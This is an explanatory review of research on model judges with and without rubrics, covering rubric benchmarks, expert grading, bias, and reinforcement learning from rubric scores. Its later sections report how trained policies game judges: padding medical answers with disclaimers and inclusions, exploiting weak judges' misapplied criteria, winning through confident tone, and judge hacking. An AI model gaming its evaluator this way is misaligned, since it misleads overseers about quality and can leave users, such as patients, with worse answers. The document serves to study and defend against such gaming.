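*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had seven judges choose the better answer in each of 1,147 pairs. Each judge worked without a rubric, then with one it wrote itself, then with one written by people who had seen only the question. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched human preferences.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gain from human rubric |
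|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 46.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 31.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 27.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 25.2 |

The benefit of a good rubric shrinks as judges improve, from 46 points for the weakest to 25 for the strongest. This is partly because six of the seven judges finished within 3 points of one another, so those that started lower had more to gain. Unaided skill therefore hardly mattered once a judge had a good rubric. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge without a rubric, finished behind DeepSeek-V3.2, the worst without one.

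These pairs exaggerate how much judges need rubrics. The researchers favoured pairs likely to mislead a judge, such as those where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. All seven judges are also older than the strongest current models, which may be harder to mislead.

The benefit of a rubric can almost disappear on more ordinary pairs. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) built a bank of criteria from past preferences and picked six for each question. These criteria raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 55.2% to 82.8% on RubricBench, but only from 87.0% to 87.2% on average across three standard benchmarks. How much a rubric helps therefore depends less on the judge's general ability than on how well it already does on the task.

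A much smaller judge still had room to improve on similar benchmarks. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3-8B averaged 76.4% without a rubric, 79.0% with a plain model-written one, and 85.8% with criteria from a model trained to compare the two answers and identify what separated them. That model had seen both answers and had learned from a far larger model, so it probably did some of the judging itself.

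### When the judge can work out the answer

Exam grading gives more direct evidence of what kind of skill can replace a rubric. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, as judges of answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. With the full marking guide, the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores, and the more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave nearly the same marks.

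Lin then removed the guidance for 12 of the questions. The agreement measure, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than the judges.

| What the judge had | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

The criteria added almost nothing once a judge had the official answer. Without that answer, marks rose by 7.4% of the maximum and judges often could no longer tell good work from bad. A mathematics question and a civics question were exceptions, because the judges could work out the answers themselves. More reasoning effort made a difference only when the official answer was missing, bringing marks closer to those given with the full guide.

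Lin didn't test the more expensive judges without the official answer, so the experiment can't show whether they needed it. No human marked the answers. The judges gave the essays nearly the same marks with or without guidance, which could mean the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell good prose from bad.

Rubrics can also make cheap and expensive judges interchangeable in a ranking. When three judges gave overall scores to 16 systems for *Prosa*, the two that disagreed most gave the same rank to only seven systems. With yes-or-no criteria, they gave the same rank to 14, and to all 16 after Malaquias Junior and colleagues removed criteria that didn't separate the systems well. The full agreement is slightly overstated, because the researchers used the same 16 systems to choose which criteria to remove. But the cheapest judge, at about $2.10 per system, gave the same ranking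 as the most expensive.

### Who should write the criteria?

When a judge uses a rubric, much of the expertise comes from the rubric's author, so a judge that writes its own may gain little. Zhang and colleagues found that self-written rubrics helped all seven judges, but five gained less than 5 points. Sun and colleagues found no average benefit on the same pairs. Their five judges averaged 57.4% without a rubric and 57.3% with rubrics they wrote themselves. GPT-5.4, which they tested separately, fell from 61.1% to 60.3%.

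The two studies even report opposite effects for the same model. GPT-4o-mini's own rubrics raised its accuracy by 6.5 points in one, from 40.2% without a rubric, and lowered it by 4.3 points in the other, from 56.1%. The instructions around the rubric evidently matter too. On the three standard benchmarks, self-written rubrics were clearly harmful, cutting GPT-OSS-120B's average from 87.0% to 78.5%. Generic criteria such as clarity and completeness may have led it to miss differences it would otherwise have detected.

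Zhang and colleagues compared generated rubrics with human ones. The five generation methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and most of the criteria they produced matched nothing on the human lists. In one case, a user asked for code to convert database queries "to handle all the cases", which is impossible, and the human rubric required the answer to say so. The model's rubric instead required particular software libraries, and so favoured an answer that falsely claimed to cover every case.

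Writing more criteria didn't solve the problem. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when the number of sampled rubrics rose from 4 to 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two criteria drawn from each human rubric, far higher than with any complete rubric it wrote itself. People also supplied the preferences that counted as correct, which may have favoured human criteria.

A model can make good criteria worse by elaborating them. People spent over 2,800 hours on the 101 research tasks and 2,593 criteria in *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). When a model rewrote the criteria with extra qualifiers and examples, the best judge's agreement with human graders fell by 19 to 22 points on yes-or-no verdicts. Short examples in the human-written criteria had raised agreement by 1 to 3 points. The rewritten criteria may have required something different from what the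 people had graded. The paper's experts had strong backgrounds in science or technology but weren't specialists in each subject, so the result mainly supports having careful people write the criteria.

Models can write useful criteria when they have good evidence of what people want. Sun and colleagues showed a model 36,591 pairs of answers with recorded preferences and asked what distinguished the better one. The resulting criteria scored 82.8% on RubricBench, against 83.1% for human rubrics. On safety, they did worse than human rubrics, at 83.8% against 92.5%. Some RubricBench pairs came from the same collection as the training pairs, which may have helped the learned criteria even though the researchers removed overlapping text.

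Rubrics also helped in *From Relevance to Utility* (2026), where rubrics generated by several models raised a judge's agreement with people about search results from 68.7% to 79.3%. Criteria for faults mattered most, and without them agreement was only 72.8%.

Agreement between judges won't reveal whether a model has shifted a rubric towards its own family's standard. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) warns that this can happen when a model revises a checklist, and finds that a checklist's content affects a judge's strictness more than the choice of judge does. The choice of judge still matters, however. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), five judges used the same rubric to train copies of a small model, whose accuracy on hard science questions then ranged from 34.5% to 40.6%.

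### Can experts write down what they know?

All this assumes that the author of a rubric can say in advance what makes an answer good. The education researcher Royce Sadler argued in *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009) that teachers often can't. An essay may strike a teacher as brilliant without scoring highly on every listed criterion. The teacher may also notice a strength or fault that isn't on the list but plainly matters. Any list includes only some of many possible criteria, and the right selection may depend on the essay.

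Observations of marking fit this account. For *Mark My Words* (2011), Sue Bloxham, Pete Boyd and Susan Orr asked 12 lecturers at two British universities to think aloud while they graded. The lecturers mostly judged each assignment as a whole. Many didn't use the written criteria, and those who did mainly used them to check or justify a grade they had already chosen.

Seeing answers can also change what a person wants from them. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues studied nine practitioners who were building automatic checks for a language model's output. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out what their criteria were. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs they had seen. The researchers called this "criteria drift".

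Suppose an editor grading 50 summaries notices at the thirtieth that a confident tone can hide a missing source, and adds a criterion about sources. To treat all the summaries alike, the editor has to regrade the first 29. A developer can reduce this problem by having experts grade a trial batch, revise the rubric, and then apply the final version to new answers.

But criteria written in advance can be valuable. The RubricBench rubrics were written by people who had not seen the answers, and they still raised every judge's accuracy by at least 25 points. Sadler's argument is better as an explanation of why judges make mistakes even with good rubrics than as a reason for a developer to do without them.

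A judge may learn from examples some of what a list of criteria leaves out. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, gives its judge 15 to 40 weighted criteria per task, along with work that experts have already graded. The judge can then see how an expert applied the standard, even if the expert couldn't fully explain it.

### Expertise or prejudice?

An expert's unexplained grade may rest on experience or on something that should have no influence, and nobody can tell which from the grade alone. In *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation* (2020), David Quinn asked over 1,500 American teachers to grade the same piece of a child's writing, with details changed to suggest either a Black or a white author. Teachers rated the "Black" version lower when they judged loosely whether it was at grade level. Quinn found no evidence of a difference when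 they used a rubric with clearly defined criteria.

One writing sample can't show that rubrics always remove bias. A rubric can also contain prejudice, but people can read it and object. The lawyers who chose between legal answers without a rubric favoured longer ones, and it took a separate experiment to discover this.

Asking the judge for reasons helps only if the reasons determined the verdict. The lecturers in the British study often decided on the grade first and found their justification afterward. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar case in which a model judge compared two pieces of code. It stated that one answer failed a "must-have" criterion, then chose that answer anyway because its explanation of the problem was better.

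If an expert claims to see something that the rubric misses, either other experts should notice it without knowing the first expert's verdict, or it should predict an outcome that people can check later, such as whether a client sends the work back. If neither happens, a developer has no good reason to prefer the expert's judgment to the rubric.

### What should a judge show before it gets discretion?

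A developer should ask for the same kind of evidence from a model judge, using answers from the field where it will work. The developer can start by having the judge answer a sample of the questions itself. Lin's results suggest that if the judge can't answer them correctly, it should at least have a reference answer when it grades.

The judge should then grade without a rubric and match experts about as well as they match one another. The "alternative annotator test", which *Rubrics Carry the Standard* mentions, makes this comparison fair by leaving out one expert at a time and checking whether the judge or that expert agrees better with the rest. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also recommends separating cases where the human raters were unanimous from those where they split. Mistakes on unanimous cases are much stronger evidence that a judge lacks skill.

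Agreement on ordinary answers may be weak evidence that a judge catches rare, serious faults, so the developer should plant some. An expert could add a dangerous drug combination to a sound medical answer and check that the verdict changes. The verdict should stay the same when the expert changes only the wording or adds harmless padding. A judge that misses 5% of planted faults would still catch all 60 in a set of 60 about one time in twenty, because 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046. A perfect result on 60 faults is therefore reasonable evidence of a miss rate below 5%, but not of one below 1%.

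Finally, the same judge should grade the same answers with a good rubric. If its grades are closer to the experts' grades with the rubric, it should keep using the rubric, even if it looks skilled without one. The developer should repeat these tests for each new field and each new version of the model, since both can change how strictly the judge marks.

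## Which way of judging is easier to game?

Policies in training have gamed both rubrics and holistic judges. A policy trained on rubric scores tends to write long answers that collect easy points, while one trained on an overall verdict tends to pick up whatever style the judge rewards. In medicine, the field with the most evidence, training did less damage when the judge read the criteria and gave one score than when a formula added up separate verdicts on each criterion. These findings rest on much firmer evidence than the claim that Kriegsspiel players exploited the rules, because researchers can save a policy's answers throughout training and have other judges grade them.

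### How a policy learns from rubric scores

Most of the rubric studies here use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of the reinforcement learning described in the first section. It compares each answer's reward with those of the whole group of answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

It makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, then moves on to new prompts.

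Suppose four answers are equally good, but the judge gives three of them 0.50 and the fourth 0.70 because it wrongly credits one criterion. The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.087, so the fourth answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If the mistake had been worth only 0.01, the advantages would be the same, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. A tiny error can therefore steer training when the scores are otherwise equal. Marking all four answers 0.2 too low would not change the advantages, so the differences in severity that Sunkavalli measured matter little here, but a judge that favours a particular feature can do a lot of damage.

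### When the judge misapplies the rubric

A policy can gain undeserved points when the judge credits criteria the answer fails, or when the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but did not influence training. The weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with it on 92% in both fields.

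Every 25 training steps, the training judge and the panel graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts. The researchers looked at criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
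| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score for the answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising. The policy's score on HealthBench, which played no part in training, followed the same pattern as the panel's. It rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. Larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters wrote better answers, but under the weak judge their exploitation rate also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

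The 65% probably overstates how much of the policy's learning was exploitation. A criterion counts as newly credited whenever the verdict changes from no to yes, so an inconsistent judge produces new credits even if the policy has learned nothing. As real improvement slows, these accidental credits make up a larger share of the total. They can't explain the whole result, because the panel's score fell while the training judge's rose. The measure also misses some exploitation, because it requires all three panel members to reject a criterion.

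Some of the 15–21% may be the panel's mistakes rather than the training judge's. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical experts, GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as the panel members, with a macro F1 of 80.2 against their 79.7 to 80.9.

GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in that comparison, about 4 points below GPT-OSS-120B, yet it wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria during training. The experts had graded ordinary answers, while training pushes a policy towards answers that its judge gets wrong. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers can therefore be a poor guide to how easily a policy will exploit it.

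The researchers sorted 53,447 criteria wrongly marked as met into three groups. In 36% of cases the answer met only part of the criterion, in 35% it implied something the criterion required it to state, and in 29% it covered the right topic but made a different point. These shares were nearly the same for both judges, so the strong judge seems to make the same kinds of mistakes, but fewer of them. The most common single mistake, at 33%, was passing an answer that met only one of two joined requirements, so splitting such criteria in two should help.

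The training judge's score is no guide to when to stop, since in every run it peaked at or near the end. Asking the panel at every check is expensive, so the researchers also tried a measure that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

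The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to answer as if it could see the rubric. Within each run, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. A developer could stop training when the gap peaks, without paying for a panel.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged the same pairs without them. Both methods produced a clear winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the trained model won with the rubrics and lost without them.

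The judges without rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table shows how the ratings changed after training for both the study's own medical prompts and HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Change, medical prompts | Change, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
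| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The average answer to the medical prompts grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The researchers say this happened because the rubrics mostly reward including things. They used a model to classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that an answer meets by containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to being correct or avoiding a fault. Listing facts that an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble.

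After training, the policy met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, which carried most of the weight, up from 27.6%. It met 49.6% of the other criteria, down from 51.6%. The biggest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. These are easy to add to any medical answer, whether or not the patient needs them.

### Are the judges without a rubric right?

No person compared the two sets of answers, so the case against the trained model rests on other models' opinions. Those models were also given instructions that named the qualities in the table and told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That preference is reasonable, but it penalizes the sort of answer that the rubrics had encouraged.

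The factual rating also depended on the number of errors, with one or two minor errors earning a 5 and five or more earning a 1. An answer three times as long would therefore score lower even if each of its claims was just as likely to be true. Something like this seems to have happened. When the policy's answers to a given prompt met more inclusion criteria, they also contained more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false ones (0.20). The share of false claims hardly changed (−0.01), so the policy doesn't seem to have become more careless with each claim, though the extra false claims may still leave a patient worse off.

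The researchers also acknowledge that the link between inclusion criteria and worse answers is only a correlation. They didn't vary the balance of the criteria and retrain the model. They suggest that the effects were smaller on HealthBench because its rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on inclusion. But that can't explain why the overall rating fell less, because the policy never trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the judges who gave the ratings didn't see them. The different questions are a likelier reason. Each set-up also had only one training run, so some of the differences between runs may be luck.

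The medical result has held up in a separate study, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which used a different policy. Two judges without rubrics compared trained models with untrained ones. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 94%. In science, DeepSeek preferred it in 1% of pairs and Luna in 90%, so the judges disagreed about whether training had helped. In creative writing, both almost always preferred the trained model.

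### Is the formula to blame?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum, which lets minor points make up for a major failure, as in the chest-pain example. Two criteria of equal weight add the same amount to the reward even if one requires clinical reasoning and the other only a stock phrase. In the test with edited answers described earlier, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points. When an answer had to meet every criterion in a group, the same edit lowered the reward by 0.3.

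Grouping criteria makes improving on one of them worth more when the policy is likely to meet the others. Suppose the policy meets two easy criteria 90% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time, independently, and each has a weight of 1. If the score is their sum, improving on any of them by 10 percentage points adds 0.1 to the expected score. If they instead form a group worth 3 points, earned only if all three are met, the expected score is 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.486. Improving on an easy criterion by 10 points then adds 0.054, while improving on the hard one by the same amount adds 0.243, or 4.5 times as much.

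The proposed remedy, ProRubric (short for "protocol-level rubrics"), uses a model to sort the items in each checklist into two to five groups before training. In medicine, the groups follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency. The model rewrites each group as one description and adds one of the failure clauses described earlier. A policy with 4 billion parameters trained this way scored 36.8 for appropriateness, compared with 26.0 under the weighted sum. A policy with 8 billion parameters scored 45.8, compared with 29.5.

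Appropriateness fell early in training under the weighted sum. In a repeat of the smaller runs, it dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps, while ProRubric's policy was still at 50.3. When told only "My baby has a fever", the policy trained on the sum wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, while ProRubric's policy wrote 5,300 and met both. Length alone doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers halved the response limit under the weighted sum, answers became 42% shorter but appropriateness barely moved, reaching 27.1.

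The formula is only part of the explanation. Training on the weighted sum lowered the smaller model's appropriateness by 28 points, and ProRubric recovered fewer than 11 of them. The model trained with ProRubric also wrote answers more than three times as long as the untrained model's, partly because points still add up across groups. The missing penalties that Mahmoud and colleagues describe may account for some of the remaining loss. ProRubric's failure clauses are new penalties, and removing them led to a 2.3-point drop. The two explanations are compatible, since a sum rewards easy additions and a rubric with few penalties rarely deducts points for them.

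ProRubric's judge gives a single verdict on each group of criteria. This looks risky because the judge has to check several requirements at once, and Mahmoud and colleagues' judges often made mistakes when doing that. It might be safer to have the judge rule on each criterion separately and use a formula to check whether the whole group holds, but the study didn't test this.

### Dropping criteria at random

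Another remedy is to keep changing which criteria count. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, left out a random 30% or 50% of each rubric at every training step, so that a policy could not rely on the same easy criterion. Every answer in a group was scored on the same remaining criteria, which kept the scores comparable.

GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, also graded the policy's answers to benchmark questions outside the training set. With the full rubric, Sonnet's score for the largest medical policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. The scores below are Sonnet's averages late in training, from step 400 to step 600.

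| Policy size | Medicine: full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Science: full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the largest policy still fell 16 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped. Stopping early would have worked better, since the same policy trained with the full rubric scored 67.5 at its best checkpoint, 10 points above the late average with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't afford a strong judge to find the peak.

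Randomly dropping criteria works less well when several of them reward the same thing, as is often the case in rubrics. If three criteria overlap and each has an even chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria as a block removes all three half the time, and this raised Sonnet's late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Gains of this size may be due to chance, because nearly every figure comes from a single training run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, which the researchers trained twice with each kind of dropout. Ordinary dropout scored 26.2 in the first run and 23.1 in the second, while block dropout scored 25.1 and 25.9. The reported gain of 2.8 for block dropout comes from the second runs. In the first runs, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 higher.

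### Letting code check the facts

Persuasive wording can't make a program accept a wrong number. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses programs to check answers to questions about images. For criteria with an exact answer, a model copies the relevant value from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. The model isn't given the correct value, so it can't fill it in by mistake when the response leaves it out. A separate prompt covers criteria that need judgment.

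The researchers tested the system on 1,000 deliberately faulty responses, 250 of each type. The table shows how often it gave undeserved credit.

| Faulty response | Code checks, correct value hidden | No code checks | Code checks, correct value visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| Written to fool the judge | 18.0% | 21.2% | 22.4% |

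Hiding the correct value mattered about as much as using code. The differences are modest, and the error rate remains fairly high on responses written to fool the judge, because a model still has to read the response before the program can check anything. The method also better suits subjects where more of the criteria have an exact answer to check. About 61% of the criteria in this study's test data had one, and the share would probably be much lower for medical advice or creative writing.

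### Attacking a rubric before training

A developer can also look for a rubric's weaknesses before a policy learns to exploit them. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a poor answer that meets every criterion, another confirms that the answer is poor, and a third revises the rubric to catch the fault. The process repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, a rubric about the capital of France checked only that the answer named Paris, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The revised rubric caught the error.

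Rubrics repaired this way picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible weaknesses instead of writing an actual bad answer. The rubrics hardly grew, from an average of 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

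Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The study didn't track undeserved credit during training, so its evidence on gaming is indirect. For example, with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the best rival's rubrics gave a slightly higher win rate than the repaired ones on one benchmark (40.0% against 39.6%), but a lower one after a correction for length (31.9% against 33.6%). The rival's policy apparently won some comparisons just by writing more.

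Unrepaired rubrics written by models can be very easy to exploit. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests them on tasks that nobody can complete from the evidence supplied, so an honest answer has to say so. On 45 tasks selected as a stress test, adversarial answers exploited at least 36% of each model's rubrics. They exploited none of the rubrics that followed an explicit statement of what an answer could and couldn't claim. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary tasks. For one model, changing only the method of verifying the exploits raised the rate from 33% to 76%.

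### What can a policy exploit in a holistic judge?

A holistic judge has no list of easy points to exploit, but researchers have found that model judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and text like their own. Length bias is more dangerous in training than position bias because a policy can make every answer longer but can't control whether its answer appears first or second. Position bias mostly makes verdicts less reliable, and a developer can reduce it by showing each pair in both orders and combining the results.

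A judge's preference for its own text is harder to establish, because the judge may simply share the writer's standards, as the Claude judges may have in the legal experiment. Training can also teach a policy to suit one family of models. The medical policies in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* were trained on rewards from Doubao-mini. After training, a judge from the same family passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on nearly half of the physicians' criteria, up from about a quarter before. That judge applied criteria, but an overall score could hide the same drift. The final test should therefore use a judge from another family.

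Small judges are especially easy to game. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained a policy to reply as a person would in conversation, with Qwen2.5-3B as the judge. The replies became long, repetitive and far too agreeable. Filters stopped some of this, and a reward based on length stopped more, but the policy then learned other ways to score well. The same replies worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was not used in training.

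A single right answer doesn't protect a judge from being gamed either. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning easily exploits language models that judge mathematics without special training. But a policy can learn to exploit a weakness only after finding it by chance. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested this with a deliberately flawed judge. In one run, exploitation began at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 faulty answers. In another, the policy produced only 5 such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the flaw. A judge may therefore look safe with one policy and fail with another that writes differently.

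### Does comparing answers make a judge easier to distract?

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether a change of tone could change a judge's preference. They first recorded which answer each judge preferred in pairs from MT-Bench. A model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more confident, elaborate or flattering, with instructions to leave its facts and errors unchanged. The judges evaluated the pair again, either by comparing the answers side by side or by scoring each one from 1 to 7.

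The rewriting reversed about 35% of preferences when judges compared answers in pairs, but only 9% when they scored each answer separately. All three changes of tone worked about equally well. The researchers also gave the judges answers that a program had confirmed followed a set of formatting instructions equally well, and counted how often the judges called them equal.

| Judge | Reversed, pairwise | Reversed, pointwise | Called equal, pairwise | Called equal, pointwise |
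|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

The pairwise judges could declare a tie but hardly ever did. When two answers were equally good, they seem to have chosen by tone, although their instructions asked only about formatting. The larger judges were no more resistant to this than the smaller ones.

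Pointwise judges may be steady partly because their scores are coarse. A judge that gave every answer a 6 would never change its preference, but it would be useless. The researchers therefore compared answers that followed all the formatting instructions with answers that broke some of them. Both methods usually recognised the better answer. When the worse answer also sounded confident, pairwise accuracy dropped sharply, particularly if that answer broke only one or two instructions, while pointwise accuracy held steady. So the pointwise scores were informative, at least for faults that a program could detect.

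An assertive tone could also raise a system's rank. The researchers made the answers of the three lowest-ranked systems on MT-Bench more assertive without improving their content. These systems climbed considerably under pairwise judging, but their ranks changed less when the judge scored each answer separately.

The study tested only four judges, all older open models. Tripathi and colleagues left out GPT models, partly because those models have a strong position bias. On MT-Bench's open-ended questions, a confident or polite answer may be a better one, so not every reversal there was necessarily a mistake. Both methods asked for one overall verdict, so the results support scoring answers separately but don't show that a rubric would be safer.

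Pairwise choice may help a judge notice small differences in quality, but the same sensitivity lets a policy gain reward through small changes in style. This weakens the legal experiment's case for using pairwise choice in training. The extra sensitivity may well be worth the risk in a one-off comparison between answers that nobody has optimised for the judge.

### From preference models to rubrics

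The gaming of holistic scores predates rubric training. Before developers used off-the-shelf language models as judges, they commonly trained a separate model on people's choices between answers and used its single score as the reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tracked what happens when a policy keeps optimising such a score. The quality the score was meant to measure rose and then fell, while the score kept rising.

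One response was to use several preference models at once, so that a policy would have to exploit errors in all of them. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in *Helping or Herding?* (2024) that this reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, because the models can make the same errors.

Rubrics can still be exploited, even though their explicit criteria were supposed to make that harder. Yang, Guo and colleagues found the same rise and fall under rubric rewards, as did Mahmoud and colleagues with their weak judge. The strength of the judge still matters a great deal. The strong judge avoided the later fall in rubric quality, but it didn't prevent the long answers that judges without a rubric disliked.

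### One score or many, from the same criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest to a direct comparison, because it used the same judge and the same criteria to reward different copies of a policy. Giving one score for the whole list preserved more appropriateness in medicine than adding up separate verdicts, but made little difference in science. It also did better in dialogue in all three pairs of runs. A likely reason is that a judge giving one score can keep easy points from making up for a bad decision, which adding up verdicts can't do.

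That result isn't a reason to drop the rubric, since Gunjal and colleagues' policies did worse when the judge gave an overall score without one. None of these studies trained matching policies, one with a rubric and one with a completely free judge, and then had people compare the answers, so it is unclear whether a free judge's biases or a rubric's gaps do more harm.

Once gaming has begun, undeserved points are easier to trace under a rubric, though an overall score may be harder for a policy to inflate with easy points. Because the training judge had ruled on every criterion separately, Mahmoud and colleagues could find the credits that the panel rejected and work out what had gone wrong with each. If two holistic judges disagree about an answer, a developer learns that something is wrong but has to search the whole answer to find out what.

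## Can a judge follow rules and still use discretion?

A model judge can do both if it scores with a rubric and may change that score only within a limit. In Epstein's wargame, judges that started from a rulebook contradicted themselves much less often than free judges, but nobody has checked whether the changes they made improved the rulings. Other designs lock the rubric's wording, add criteria as new faults appear, or drop criteria that judges can't apply consistently.

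### A semi-rigid procedure for a model judge

A semi-rigid procedure could have four steps:

1. The judge rules on each criterion, and a formula calculates the score.
2. The judge may raise or lower that score by up to a fixed limit, but has to give a reason.
3. The system logs the original score, the change and the reason.
4. People review the logged changes, along with a sample of answers that the judge left alone.

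Suppose the limit is 0.20 and the judge grades three replies to the chest-pain question. Reply A urges emergency care and names the likely causes. Reply B meets every criterion except the one about calling an ambulance. Reply C meets all five criteria but also suggests taking a neighbour's heart tablets.

| Reply | Rubric score | Judge's reason | Change | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.53 | Puts the one urgent instruction first | +0.15 | 0.68 |
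| B | 0.67 | Never tells the user to get emergency help | −0.20 | 0.47 |
| C | 1.00 | Recommends someone else's medicine | −0.20 | 0.80 |

The changes put A above B, but C still comes first despite its dangerous advice. With a limit of 0.50, the judge could lower C to 0.50, below A. But a wider limit also allows more inconsistency. Even if the verdicts on the criteria stay the same, the scores from two runs can differ by up to twice the limit, which is 0.40 here and would be the whole scale with a limit of 0.50. A developer could instead keep the narrow limit and have the judge send any dangerous answer to a person.

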